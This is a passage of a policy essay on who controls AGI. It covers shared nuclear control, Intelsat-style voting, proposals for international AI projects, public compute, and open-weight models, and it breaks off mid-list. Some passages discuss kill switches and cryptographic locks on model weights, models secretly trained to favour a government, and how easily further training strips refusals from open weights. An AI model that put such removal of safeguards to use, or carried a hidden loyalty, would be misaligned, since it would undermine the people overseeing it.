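Some people want several states to develop AGI together, partly because a US President could probably dismiss the board of an American project but not the government of a partner such as Japan or Germany. States have tried to share control of important technologies before, with very different results.

### Two attempts to share control of the atomic bomb

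In August 1943 Roosevelt and Churchill signed the secret Quebec Agreement, which brought British scientists into the Manhattan Project. The agreement barred each country from using the bomb against anyone else without the other's consent. Britain agreed to its use against Japan in July 1945, about a month before Hiroshima.

Britain never refused consent, so nobody knows whether a refusal would have stopped the attack. The bombs, the plants that made them and the aircraft that carried them were American. Most members of Congress did not know about the agreement when they passed the 1946 Atomic Energy Act, which cut off most sharing of nuclear information, even with Britain. Leading senators learned of the consent clause in 1947 and demanded its removal, at a time when Britain badly needed American economic aid. In January 1948 Britain gave up its right of consent in return for limited technical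 cooperation.

The United States had proposed something much more ambitious in June 1946, when the financier Bernard Baruch presented a plan to the United Nations for an international authority. It would own or manage all nuclear activities dangerous to world security, and license and inspect the rest. No country could use its Security Council veto to escape punishment for breaking the rules. Once the system was working, the United States would stop making bombs and dispose of those it had.

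The Soviet Union wanted the opposite order, with a ban and the destruction of existing bombs first and controls afterwards. It also insisted on keeping its veto, because the United States and its allies could easily outvote it. Under Baruch's plan it would have had to admit inspectors and give up its own bomb programme while the Americans kept their bombs until they were satisfied with the controls. The Americans would not disarm in return for a promise. In December 1946 the UN's atomic energy commission approved the plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the plan was never adopted. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949.

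### How CERN and Intelsat divided votes

Twelve European states founded CERN in 1954. Each member has one vote on its council, although Germany pays about a fifth of the budget. Most decisions need only a simple majority, but the council tries to reach consensus. CERN's founding convention rules out military work and requires the laboratory to publish its results or make them generally available. Large members can tolerate equal votes partly because particle physics produces neither weapons nor large profits.

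Intelsat was more important commercially and politically than CERN. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) explains that the United States could have built a satellite network alone, but wanted a diplomatic victory over the Soviet Union and a system that also reached poor countries. Under the first agreements, in 1964, each member's votes depended on its expected use of the network. The United States started with about 60 percent of the votes, and its share could not fall below 50.5 percent.

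Fourteen kinds of important decision also needed 12.5 percent of the votes from other members. For some of these, including budgets and launches, the requirement dropped to 8.5 percent if members had not agreed within 60 days. Canada, Australia and Japan together had exactly that share, so the Europeans could delay these decisions but not block them. In practice, members made most decisions unanimously.

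In return for these favourable terms, the United States promised to negotiate permanent terms later. The new agreements took effect in 1973 and capped the American vote at 40 percent, however much the country used the network. For important decisions, Intelsat's board needed the support of either at least four governors together holding two-thirds of the votes, or all but three of the governors. The United States could usually prevent the first kind of majority on its own, but not the second.

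Intelsat later faced competition from regional satellites and undersea cables, and the end of the Cold War reduced its diplomatic value. A US law passed in 2000 would have restricted Intelsat's access to the American market unless it privatised, which it did in 2001.

### Proposals for AI

Forethought has drafted a treaty for an "Intelsat for AGI" with nine founding members. Five are the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which already share intelligence as the Five Eyes. The others are the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, which are important to the supply of advanced chips. Taiwan makes most of those chips, but it is not a founder because leaving it out might make China more willing to join.

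The project would hire one or more companies, such as Anthropic or OpenAI, and pay for training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than they would otherwise attempt. Member states would need the project's approval to train any other model with more than 10²⁷ operations. If the technology allows, the project would encrypt its weights and give each of the nine founders a part, and six founders would have to agree to decrypt them.

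Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes a US-led partnership that would include Taiwan, other allies, and companies such as Nvidia and Alphabet. Belfield models the partnership on the F-35 fighter programme, which assigns countries to tiers based on their contributions. A country's tier affects how much technology it receives and how soon it gets aircraft. Belfield ranks the partnership above private and national projects for legitimacy, safety, peacefulness and resistance to misuse, second for security, and last for feasibility. These ranks are one researcher's judgement and do not show how far apart the options are.

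The F-35 programme also shows how little protection a junior partner can have. Turkey helped pay for the aircraft's development and made parts for it. The United States expelled Turkey from the programme in 2019 for buying Russian air defence missiles, and Turkey never received the jets it had ordered.

Abecassis and colleagues propose a partnership of middle powers, without the United States or China, that would have a few core laboratories and pooled public compute. They note that 87 of the 100 most-cited machine learning researchers come from or work in other countries. This overstates the available talent, because it includes people who have moved to the United States and may not want to leave. They project that a leading training run will cost about $6.6 billion in 2028, on a chip cluster costing $20.6 billion.

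People have used the label "CERN for AI" loosely, for general AI research, AI for social benefit, safety research and frontier development. Belfield prefers the F-35 comparison for frontier models because AI has far more military value than particle physics. Copying CERN's rules exactly would also cause problems for a frontier project, because it would have to publish all its results, presumably including the model weights.

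| Proposal | Members | Votes | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forethought's "Intelsat for AGI" | Nine founders, and others that buy equity | By equity, with 52 percent for the United States | Encrypted and split among the founders |
| Belfield's partnership | The United States, its allies and companies | No formula | At highly secure shared facilities |
| Abecassis and colleagues' partnership | Middle powers | For the founders to decide | For the founders to decide |
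| A literal CERN for AI | States that join | One per member | Published |

### What governments did in 2026

On 22 September 2026, leaders and ministers from 21 countries joined the European Commission in calling for mandatory tests of frontier models before release, according to *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026). They also asked UN members to consider a new body that would set standards, check compliance and convene states when AI crossed agreed thresholds. This body would supervise others' AI projects rather than run its own. Germany, Canada and Australia signed, but the United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India did not. Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, wants to broker a global AI agreement during the country's coming G20 presidency.

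The Kyoto Vision for a Golden Age of Science is a more modest step, a shared agenda for government research that covers access to data, computing and research integrity (Daws, 2026, *17 countries set out AI priorities for government science research*).

Europe has come closest to a joint project. On 2 December, the European Commission and seven countries (Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and Poland) launched the European Future AI Initiative, a non-profit laboratory. It will start with more than €1 billion, according to Élysée's *Europe Launches EFAI* (2026). Private partners, including the American chipmaker AMD, have committed €800 million over five years. Work should begin in the second quarter of 2027, according to Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab*.

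The participating countries also plan to provide 100 million hours of chip time a year, equal to about 11,400 chips running continuously. OpenAI was using the equivalent of 1.7 million H100s at the end of 2025, roughly 150 times as many, although newer chips in Europe would narrow the gap. The laboratory is meant for research that is too long-term for venture capital and goes beyond today's large language models. It might find a better method, but it does not have the compute to compete with OpenAI on large language models.

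### One vote in an "Intelsat for AGI"

Under Forethought's plan for an international AGI project, the United States holds 52 percent of the equity and the other eight founders hold 15 percent between them. Another 10 percent is for all countries in good standing, meaning those that have not trained large models without permission or attacked members. The remaining 23 percent is for sale to other countries, companies and individuals, but only countries can vote.

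Releasing a model is a "major decision", which needs two-thirds of the votes. If countries buy all the equity on sale and every share they hold carries a vote, the United States has 52 of 100 votes and needs about 15 more. The other eight founders have 15, so if all of them agree, the release passes with 67. If these eight hold equal stakes and one refuses, the total falls to about 65 and the United States needs votes from elsewhere.

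If companies buy the 23 percent instead, or nobody does, only 77 votes exist. The United States' 52 are then 67.5 percent of the total, just over the two-thirds it needs to release the model alone. It would lose this power once other countries had bought more than 1 percent of the equity, because 52 is exactly two-thirds of 78. It is unclear from the plan whether the 10 percent for countries in good standing carries votes or only profits. If it carries only profits, other countries would have to buy more than 11 percent to end this power.

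Forethought's summary of the plan also requires two-thirds of the founders (six of the nine) to agree to a major decision, a condition missing from its draft treaty. Any four founders could then stop the release, even four with few votes, such as New Zealand, Canada, Australia and the Netherlands. This requirement limits the United States more reliably than the percentages do.

| Decision | Can the United States pass it alone? | Can it block it? | Can the others stop it? |
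|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Yes | Yes | No |
| Major, under the draft treaty | Only if other countries hold few votes | Yes | Yes, with more than a third of the votes |
| Major, under the summary | No | Yes | Yes, with four founders or more than a third of the votes |

Major decisions include the choice of developer, limits on the model's behaviour, deployment, publication of weights and changes to the treaty. They do not include starting or stopping a training run. The United States could therefore order a run alone, as long as it followed a safety policy approved by two-thirds of the votes, and could outvote all the other members 52 to 48 if they tried to halt it.

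Enforcing the treaty is also a major decision. The other members have at most 48 percent of the votes, so they could not punish the United States for breaking the rules. Baruch considered this kind of veto unacceptable. Forethought proposes this veto because it doubts the United States would join on worse terms.

### Whose soil the machines are on

The project's votes would matter only if the losing state obeyed them. Half of the compute would be in the United States, where the government could order police or soldiers to seize the data centres. A treaty might not prevent this for long, because Presidents have left treaties without asking Congress, as George W. Bush did with the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002. The other half would be in the other founders' territory, where the United States could not seize it as easily. But if the United States had the weights, half the compute of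 a very large project might be enough for it to continue alone.

Intelsat's members faced a similar imbalance, because the United States was the only Western country able to launch communications satellites. When France and Germany built their own, Symphonie, the Americans agreed to launch it in 1974 only on condition that it did not compete commercially with Intelsat. This helped persuade European governments to pay for their own rocket, Ariane.

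Allies have more to bargain with in AI. The Dutch company ASML is the only supplier of machines that the most advanced chip factories need, and Taiwan's TSMC makes most of the chips. Withholding either would slow an American project mainly by depriving it of future chips, since those already in American data centres would keep running. Belfield also points out that East Asian allies rely on the United States for defence against China, which makes a threat to cut off supplies less believable.

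A partnership of middle powers would depend on chips sold by American companies. Abecassis and colleagues want it to use compute that its members host and own as far as possible, but they assume it would still have access to those chips. The United States could restrict the sales even though it would have no vote in the partnership.

### Machines that need several states' consent

Technical locks, such as encrypting the stored weights, could make it harder for a host to ignore its partners. Cryptographers have known since 1979 how to split a key into nine parts so that any six can rebuild it and any five reveal nothing about it. If each founder held one part, the United States would need five other founders to decrypt the weights.

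This method is mature, but it protects only the encrypted copy. To run a model, the chips need the weights in usable form, and whoever controls the building may then be able to copy them. Some processors and AI chips can keep data encrypted while they work, so that even the machine's owner cannot read it. However, in October 2025 researchers extracted secret keys from protected server processors with equipment costing less than $1,000. A state with its own engineers and unlimited access to the building could try much more.

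Kill switches would apply once the weights were in use. Forethought wants the leaders of all the founding states to have access to switches in the project's data centres, to guard against an American takeover. A remote switch is easy to build, but a host could disconnect it before seizing the machines. The switch would work better if the machines stopped whenever they lost contact, as in Bostrom's scheme of regular signed messages. Letting each founder use the switch alone would offer the best protection against a takeover, but one hacked or reckless government could then shut down all the machines. A milder version would let each founder destroy only the chips it owns.

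The most thorough safeguard would be built into the chips. Belfield describes "multiparty control", in which a training run can start only after every party has approved it with a cryptographic signature. If nine founders had to sign, any one of them could block a run, even one that the United States could get approved by 52 votes to 48. For most training decisions, this would give small founders far more power than their votes do.

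Multiparty control is also the least ready. In Belfield's plan, states would first register advanced chips and carry out random audits while engineers develop the locks. Manufacturers would then add the locks to later generations of chips, so those already in data centres would not have them. The other founders would also need to inspect the design and any software updates, because an American company such as Nvidia could otherwise supply a way around the lock. No frontier developer is known to train models under such a system, so for now an international project would depend mainly on its members keeping their promises.

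### Would others accept it, and would they stop racing?

The nine founding countries of an "Intelsat for AGI" have about 9 percent of the world's population, compared with 4 percent for the United States alone, so the project would be only slightly more representative than a national one. Forethought concedes that the arrangement is unjust to most of humanity, but defends it as perhaps the only feasible way to give other countries any real say.

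Whether the project reduces racing depends mostly on China. Member companies would no longer compete at the frontier, and a larger lead might give the project time to pause. China could buy equity and join, or stay outside in good standing by not training very large models without permission. In return for that restraint, it would get restricted access to some of the project's models, a share of the profits, and a promise that members would not use AI to violate its sovereignty.

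That share is small. Countries in good standing split 10 percent, half of it equally and half by population. If every country took part and the project distributed $1 billion, the United States would receive $520 million from its own stake, while China would receive about $9 million unless it bought equity. China would also have to trust a promise from a project in which the United States could block any punishment. The Soviet Union refused a similar bargain in 1946, when it too would have had to stop its own work while the leading country continued. Cutting China off from AI trade might put more pressure on it than the plan's rewards would, but it could also convince Chinese leaders that they need their own AGI.

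Belfield thinks a joint project with China is neither feasible nor desirable, because of the military stakes and the risk of theft. A partnership of allies could still agree on limits with China, but the two separate projects would then have to monitor each other.

### Slowness and leaks

International projects have a reputation for being slow. CERN approved its largest machine, the Large Hadron Collider, in 1994 and switched it on in 2008. Intelsat was much faster. Its first agreements came two years after the US law that set the plan in motion, and its first satellite launched eight months later. According to Forethought, this was possible because the United States negotiated with a small group, had most of the technology and left the hardest questions for later. Those later negotiations took more than two years, and the new agreements took effect almost two years after that, even though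 the members already had a working system.

The same choices could speed up an AI project but make it less legitimate, because a small group leaves most countries out and an American majority gives the other members less control. Requiring six of nine founders to approve each release would take time. That delay would be useful if a model was dangerous, but harmful if the members urgently needed it to defend against an attack.

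More members also mean more people who could leak secrets. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who joined the Manhattan Project with the British mission, passed bomb designs to the Soviet Union. Theodore Hall, an American, did the same, so a purely national project would have leaked too. Intelsat gave its members free access to all its inventions and technical data. An AGI project could share much less by letting members use a model without giving them its weights or training methods, but members would then find it harder to check whether the model had been trained to secretly favour one government.

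### If the project became a world government

An international project would reduce the danger that one leader controls AGI, but might concentrate power globally. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) argues that the first AGI project could become a world government without anyone planning it. The project's board would decide what principles its AI followed. If that AI quickly improved itself into superintelligence, the board might be able to automate nearly the whole economy, build an army and prevent anyone else from catching up. The argument depends on very fast progress, which Forethought considers fairly likely but far from certain.

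On that assumption, Forethought prefers a coalition of democracies to a company or a single government, because if one member turned authoritarian, the others could resist it. But a coalition would be harder to restrain from outside. A company's own government can step in, and other states could threaten a lone country with war or a loss of chip supplies. A coalition with most of the world's chip industry and several strong armies would be less vulnerable to both threats.

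Bullock (2025), in *Towards a Global Agency for Governing Artificial General Intelligence*, explores a more inclusive body, supported by the United Nations, the engineering association IEEE, governments and companies. Bullock lists centralised power and limited democratic accountability among its main difficulties. Forethought thinks that expanding a coalition of democracies into a global democracy would bring a fairly small benefit, because moving from one ruler to a hundred million voters multiplies the number of people represented by a hundred million, while including the rest of humanity multiplies it by only another ten or so. That reasoning treats representation mainly as a source of diverse moral views. But people left out would bear the same risks as the members, and could object to having no vote even if some voters in the coalition shared their opinions.

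Forethought proposes fixing each country's voting power in advance, because a state might otherwise gain votes by creating huge numbers of digital citizens. It would also make the treaty temporary, with permanent arrangements due within five years of AGI or by 2045, whichever came first. Intelsat's members did renegotiate, and the United States accepted fewer votes. But everyone expected its lead in satellites to shrink, and it still needed other countries to use the network. If AGI widened the American lead, and the United States no longer needed its partners' chips or researchers, it would have much less reason to give up its majority.

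## Public computing centres and publicly built models

A government can also build its own AI resources without changing who owns the AI companies. It can buy computing time for universities and start-ups, run data centres, or pay researchers to train a model that anyone may use. Supporters call this public AI. A shareholding like the one Sanders proposes would give the public a say inside OpenAI or Anthropic, while a public model would give people an alternative if they disliked what those companies offered. How much that limits the companies depends on the quality of the public model, which in turn depends on how much compute public bodies have.

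### NAIRR and its borrowed machines

The National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR) gives American researchers and teachers compute, data and models that their universities can't afford. The National Science Foundation (NSF), a federal agency that funds basic research, started it as a pilot in January 2024. According to NSF, the pilot has supported more than 800 research projects with help from over 25 private partners. The partners include Nvidia, OpenAI and Microsoft (GovExec, 2026).

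NAIRR mostly shares out machines that belong to universities, federal laboratories and companies, so the number of chips it can offer depends on what they lend. Horizon, a computer at the University of Texas that should serve NAIRR's users, is planned to have about 4,000 advanced Nvidia chips. OpenAI was already using well over 100 times that much computing power at the end of 2025.

The budget is small too. *Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem* (Bruch, 2026) reports that the San Diego Supercomputer Center will receive $35 million over five years to run a permanent operations centre. The money covers management and coordination but no new infrastructure, according to GrantExec's *Foundations for Operating the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource*. In 2023 a federal task force asked for $2.6 billion over six years.

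Researchers apply for computing time by proposing a project, and reviewers can turn it down. A company that lends computing time can presumably also stop lending it, so someone studying the faults of a commercial model may depend on credits from the company that sells it.

### CalCompute

California's 2025 law on frontier AI provides for a public computing cluster called CalCompute, preferably at the University of California. The statute, as reproduced by CounselStack, requires the cluster to include "a fully owned and hosted cloud platform" and the staff to run it. CalCompute would therefore rely less than NAIRR does on computing resources owned by others.

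So far the law provides only for a plan. A consortium of 14 people would work out the cost, the governance and the rules for choosing users, then dissolve. A state official would appoint eight of them, four from research institutions and four technology experts. Leaders of the legislature would choose the other six, three to represent labour and three to represent the public interest.

None of this takes effect until the legislature funds it. The UC CalCompute Coalition, which is campaigning for the money, says the consortium cannot form before then. The consortium's plan is due by 1 January 2027, and the State of California's *Report Section 11546.8 of the Government Code* page listed no report in August 2026. CalCompute still appears to have no chips, users or budget, and nobody has decided who would allocate its computing time.

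### Who will own Europe's gigafactories

The European Union has a much larger plan for up to seven "AI gigafactories", data centres big enough to train and run very large models, at a total cost of about €30 billion. Industry-led consortia will build and operate them, even though they will receive public money.

The Council of the European Union's *Council Regulation (EU) 2026/150* (2026) allowed the EU either to pay part of the construction cost and own that part of the computing equipment for at least five years, or to promise to buy computing time. The tender uses only the second option, according to Open Future's *The shaky sovereignty bet behind the EU's AI Gigafactories* (2026). The EU will therefore be a customer with a long contract and will own none of the chips through this funding.

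The regulation caps the EU's contribution at 17 percent of the cost of a site's computing equipment, and participating member states must at least match it. If they match it exactly, public bodies cover 34 percent of that cost and receive computing time in proportion. The private partners pay for everything else, including the running costs.

The tender has separate lots for medium and large sites. The table combines the funding figures from the Digital Skills and Jobs Platform (2026), an EU website, with the chip numbers from Holland High Tech, a Dutch industry body.

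| | Medium sites | Large sites |
|---|---|---|
| Number | Up to 4 | Up to 3 |
| Chips per site when complete | At least 75,000 | At least 100,000 |
| EU money per site, first phase | Up to €100 million | Up to €200 million |
| EU money per site, second phase | Up to €400 million | Up to €800 million |

The EU would pay €1 billion across all seven sites in the first phase and €4 billion in the second. Matching national money would bring the public total to €10 billion, a third of the €30 billion. The EU has committed only its first €1 billion, because the other €4 billion depends on a post-2027 budget that it has yet to adopt.

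No gigafactory exists yet. EuroHPC, the joint European body that runs the tender, first set a deadline of 12 November 2026, but in October it moved this to 3 December after receiving no bids, according to Economía Digital's *Europa amplía el plazo para las gigafactorías de IA* (2026). The lack of bids is weak evidence of a lack of interest, since bidders for large contracts often wait until the last days. EuroHPC later moved the deadline for medium sites to 4 February 2027 so that governments could finish their budgets, according to its *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026). Sites should open within 18 months of signing a contract, which probably means the second half of 2028 at the earliest.

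### Who will get the computing time

EuroHPC's governing board will set the rules for the EU's share of the computing time. This share must be free for public bodies and for smaller companies' own innovation work, and the board can also hold a competition for free time to build open frontier models. According to EuroHPC JU, each member state allocates the time it has bought. Portugal, for example, has offered up to €200 million for computing time at a site in Sines (The Portugal Brief, *Portugal Has Until 12 November to File Its Sines Bid*, 2026).

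The consortium can sell the remaining two-thirds or so to customers of its choice, within limits. Each site will have a public governance body made up of the European Commission and the states that pay for the site. The consortium needs this body's approval before it changes the site's ultimate owner, moves critical assets out of the EU, significantly changes the site's purpose or signs an access agreement with a foreign customer that might raise security concerns. These vetoes, which resemble a golden share, would let officials keep some foreign developers out, but they give no general power to stop a European customer from training a dangerous model.

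The plan is meant to reduce dependence on Amazon, Microsoft and Google, but it may need their money to get started, and American companies could still be the largest users. Open Future points out that the tender lets the biggest cloud companies act as anchor customers, whose early contracts make a site profitable. These companies may keep control of the capacity they rent, and the services they sell from it may be exempt from the site's sovereignty conditions. The tender does ask bidders to bring in more European customers over time.

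The chips will also come from America (Stan, 2026, *Europe opens bidding for seven AI ‘gigafactories’*). The Commission has signed letters of intent with AMD, Nvidia and Qualcomm, but the letters would not stop the US government from restricting exports.

### Apertus, a public model

Switzerland has used public compute to build its own language model. In September 2025 two federal universities, ETH Zurich and EPFL, and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre released the model, Apertus, in two sizes, 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. They trained it on Alps, a supercomputer that belongs to ETH Zurich, cost about 100 million francs and has more than 10,000 Nvidia chips.

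The training data contained 15 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) in more than 1,000 languages. About 40 percent of it was in languages other than English, including Swiss German and Romansh. The developers left out websites whose owners had asked AI companies not to collect their pages, even where older copies were available.

Training takes roughly six operations per parameter per token, so the larger model needed about 6 × 70 billion × 15 trillion, or 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations. That is below the 10²⁵ operations at which the Sanders bill would start to count a model. Training took about 6 million chip-hours, which would cost perhaps $12 million to $18 million at $2 to $3 an hour. Failed experiments, salaries and data preparation cost extra.

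Apertus is more open than most open-weight models. Its developers published the weights, the training code, intermediate versions and the means to rebuild the training data, under a licence that allows commercial use. Outsiders can therefore check what the model learned from, which should make a hidden loyalty easier to detect. They can't check this from DeepSeek's published weights.

Apertus performed respectably for a model of its size, though it was weaker than leading open models in mathematics and programming. On the developers' own set of general language tests, the 70-billion-parameter version averaged 67.5 percent before it was tuned to follow instructions, compared with 67.3 percent for Meta's Llama 3.1 of the same size and 69.8 percent for Alibaba's slightly larger Qwen2.5. Those two models had come out about a year before Apertus, and OpenAI had released GPT-5, a far more capable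 model, the month before it.

Researchers decided how Apertus should behave. They wrote a charter of principles based on Swiss values such as neutrality and consensus, asked a sample of residents whether they agreed with it, and used another AI model to score possible answers on controversial subjects by how well they followed the charter. Voters and parliament had no direct part in this. The Swiss government appoints the presidents of both universities, so in principle it can influence who leads such a project, but it did not choose the model's answers.

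The universities also gave up most of their control when they published the weights. They ask users to install an updated filter every six months to remove personal data that people have objected to, but they can't make anyone do so. In this case, public ownership moved control over the model's behaviour from a company to whoever runs a copy, and the state kept little of it.

### Thirty billion euros against $740 billion

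In 2026 Amazon plans to spend about $220 billion on data centres and other capital projects, Alphabet up to $205 billion, Microsoft about $170 billion and Meta up to $145 billion, according to Fortune. Together that is up to $740 billion, compared with about $410 billion in 2025. The gigafactories' €30 billion, or roughly $35 billion, will be spread over several years. At their planned 2026 rate, the four companies would spend that much in about 17 days, and the publicly funded third of it in less than six.

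Some of the companies' money goes on warehouses and offices, and much of their compute serves customers or runs advertising, so the gap in frontier training is smaller than these totals suggest, though still very large. If all seven gigafactories reached full size, they would have at least 600,000 chips, equivalent to about 1.4 million H100s if the chips were Nvidia B200s, which are a little over twice as fast. OpenAI alone used more than that at the end of 2025. Faster chips will be available by 2028 to both the gigafactories and OpenAI.

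The public third of a single large site with 100,000 chips could repeat the training of Apertus in about a week, even if those chips were no faster than the Swiss ones. University researchers could use it to test open-weight models thoroughly and to run experiments that they now have to leave to companies, publishing the failures as well as the successes. Auditing a closed model would still require the developer's permission or a law that gives auditors access, however much compute they have.

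Public bodies could become an independent supplier of AI models for many ordinary tasks. A ministry or hospital can run Apertus on one server with a few advanced chips, so no company can raise the price, read the requests or withdraw the model.

Frontier models would be harder to train at such a site. At 40 percent of their rated speed, 100,000 B200 chips would need about four months for a training run of 10²⁷ operations, the size above which runs would need approval under Forethought's international project. The public third of the site would need just over a year, and no one else could use that third during the run. Developers will probably have moved well beyond that size by then. Abecassis and colleagues expect the cluster for a leading run in 2028 to cost $20.6 billion, about four times as much as one gigafactory.

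Governments could pool all their computing time at all seven sites to train one model, but they would have to turn away the universities and small companies they bought that time for. Linking distant sites for one training run would also be difficult. Any serious attempt to build a frontier model would need a different budget, such as that of a multinational project.

### The case for a public supplier

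Vanderbilt University's Policy Accelerator argues in *The National Security Case for Public AI* (2024) that public bodies should own and operate cloud infrastructure, data and models, and that Congress should regulate private AI companies like utilities. Those companies would have to serve all customers on equal terms, and a chipmaker might be barred from owning a cloud company or a model developer.

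One argument is that officials gain bargaining power if they can build a system themselves, because contractors then have to offer a better price and deliver on time. In Grossman and Hart's example, a publisher with its own press no longer needs the printer's consent for a second print run. Even a mostly idle press helps the publisher bargain, because the printer knows the publisher could use it.

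Government staff who build AI would also be better at judging what companies try to sell them. They could work on problems that promise little profit, such as the administration of veterans' benefits. The Vanderbilt report warns that a contractor might withhold an essential product because its leaders disagree with the government. Public AI would reduce that risk. Because it doesn't involve taking anyone's shares, it also avoids most of the legal objections to the Sanders bill.

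Glenn Lockwood, who worked on government supercomputers before moving to the AI industry, replies in *A critique of the call for public AI* that a government cannot run the whole chain from chips to applications. He considers staffing the biggest obstacle. People who can build frontier systems are expensive, and money alone won't keep them if the mission is unclear or the workplace frustrates them. Training new staff doesn't solve this, since companies can hire them away.

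Lockwood also objects that the report overlooks how American public computing already works. The Energy Department and the National Science Foundation pay contractors and universities to run national laboratories and supercomputers, and buy the machines from companies. Much of the software that AI developers use is open source, so the government can use and improve it without building a separate version. He also doubts that public ownership would remove private influence, given how American politicians finance their campaigns.

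Apertus partly supports both sides. Publicly employed researchers built a competent model, so the shortage of staff is not an absolute barrier. But they used Nvidia's chips and a machine from the American company HPE, so they controlled the data and the training but not the supply chain. Lockwood's criticism is much weaker against the more modest kind of public AI, in which the state buys equipment and owns the result, than against the full version.

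Lockwood asked when a major technology company had ever withheld a critical product from the government over a political difference. Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon comes close, but OpenAI announced its own agreement within hours. A private competitor thus became the alternative supplier that the Vanderbilt report wanted the public sector to provide. If every company had refused, a public model like Apertus could not have replaced Claude.

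A public model good enough to replace Claude would also mean that officials could use AI for mass surveillance without needing any company's permission, which would remove one of the few outside checks on them. Publishing the model would give everyone else the same tool, but citizens would still lack the government's data and police.

### Effects on private developers

There is little evidence so far that public compute has changed what AI companies do. NSF credits the NAIRR pilot with enabling work that might otherwise have been difficult or impossible, but the number of projects mainly shows that researchers wanted the resources. Comparing the supported teams with similar teams that applied and were turned down would give better evidence of the pilot's effect.

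The clearest case of public computing affecting a company is Mistral, now one of Europe's leading AI developers. When the French start-up released its first model in 2023, it thanked the operators of Leonardo, a EuroHPC supercomputer in Italy, for their resources and help. Mistral also used a cluster from the American cloud company CoreWeave, so it might have managed without Leonardo. The public gained another competitor in the AI market but no control rights over the company.

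The gigafactory tender has led Nokia, Telia, Nscale, Verda and Skeleton to plan a joint bid for a site spread over Finland, Estonia, Latvia and Sweden, according to *Five firms team up to bid for a Nordic-Baltic AI gigafactory* (Stan, 2026). Some of these companies were already building or renting out data centres, so the EU may pay for capacity that would have existed anyway. Open Future worries that by paying for very large sites before the demand exists, the EU pushes European AI towards methods that need them.

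The Human Genome Project is a better example of a public project that limited a private one. In the late 1990s the company Celera raced this publicly funded project to sequence human DNA, and charged for access to its data. The public project put its sequences online within a day. The economist Heidi Williams later found that Celera's restrictions had reduced further research and product development on the affected genes by 20 to 30 percent. The restrictions lost their force by 2003, when the public project had sequenced those genes too. It was able to catch up because it was only a year or two behind Celera and the human genome wasn't changing. AI companies keep improving their models, so a public model that arrives a year or two late may hold down the price of older abilities but leave the companies in control of the newest ones.

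## Open-weight models and training spread over many owners

The strongest downloadable models come from private companies, not from public projects like Apertus. Moonshot AI, a Beijing start-up, published the weights of its Kimi K3.1 Pro model on 4 November 2026. Some people want many owners to pool their machines to train a model, so that no single company controls it even at the start.

### What passes to users

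Publishing weights moves some of the six control rights and leaves others where they were.

| Control right | Who holds it after publication |
|---|---|
| Ordering training | The developer for its next model, anyone with compute for altered versions of this one |
| Holding the weights | Everyone who downloads them |
| Setting behaviour | The developer at first, then each holder for its own copy |
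| Granting access | Each holder for its own copy |
| Stopping the system | Each holder for its own copy, and nobody for all copies |
| Appointing the decision-makers | The developer's owners, as before |

Every copy of an open-weight model carries the developer's early choices about training data, languages and which subjects to avoid. A user who wants something different has to train the model further to override them. A little extra training is usually enough to remove a refusal, but teaching a skill the model never learned takes much more.

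A developer can also try to keep some of the income. The software developer Simon Willison (2026) quotes the licence for Kimi K3, the previous model. Under its terms, a company that sells access to hosted models, and whose group takes in more than $20 million over 12 months, needs a separate agreement with Moonshot before using K3 commercially. Moonshot has therefore given up most of its control over K3 but kept a claim on the income, unlike Anthropic's founders, who hold a share with votes and no profits. Outlook Business reports that Moonshot has been seeking revenue-sharing deals with American technology giants.

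### Removing hacking skills before release

Nobody can recall weights once people have downloaded them, so Moonshot had to deal with any dangerous abilities in K3.1 Pro before releasing the weights. It offered the model through its own apps and servers on 23 October and promised the weights by 4 November. According to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026), the company had removed cyber-related data from the model's training material and practice exercises. It said it did not want to publish weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability".

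Moonshot measured the effect with its own test, in which models try to exploit real software flaws. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) gives the scores.

| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, without the removal | 90.5% |

The removal cancelled 9.5 points of a 57.2-point improvement over K3, or about a sixth. General programming skill, which Moonshot kept, probably explains much of the remaining improvement, since finding a flaw is nearly the same work whether the goal is to repair it or exploit it.

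DeepSeek's open model already did better on this test than K3.1 Pro, the version Moonshot released, so K3.1 Pro probably added little to what attackers could get elsewhere. The 90.5 percent version would have added more. But if every developer reasons this way, each can justify publishing anything slightly weaker than the most dangerous model already available, and one careless release raises that limit for all of them.

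Someone else could also train the missing skills back into the model. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes K3.1 Pro as K3 with a great deal of further training. Anyone with enough compute could train the model further on hacking exercises, and Moonshot would have no way to know.

### How far behind open models are

Open-weight models trail the best closed ones by a few months. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the gap by finding when a publicly available closed model first reached an open model's score on a common index. On 3 December the best open-weight model, Moonshot's K3.1 Pro, scored 337, a level that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The gap was 64 days when Moonshot published the weights, and it will keep growing until a better open model appears. The best American open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind.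 The leading closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368.

Other measures give longer delays. Epoch AI puts the average delay since January 2026 at four months. An older comparison, *How far behind are open models?*, found a gap of 4 to 6 months on public tests but 8 to 10 months on private ones, whose questions developers can't practise on. Public tests may therefore make open models look closer to the frontier than they are. All three measures compare released models, but closed developers may have stronger ones they haven't released.

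### Training one model on scattered machines

A developer normally trains a large model on chips in one place, joined by very fast connections. Groups of chips each hold a copy of the model, learn from different parts of the data, and combine what they have learned after every step. Over ordinary internet links, they would spend most of their time waiting for each other. Newer methods make the exchanges rare and small:

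1. Every participant starts with the same weights and a different part of the training data.
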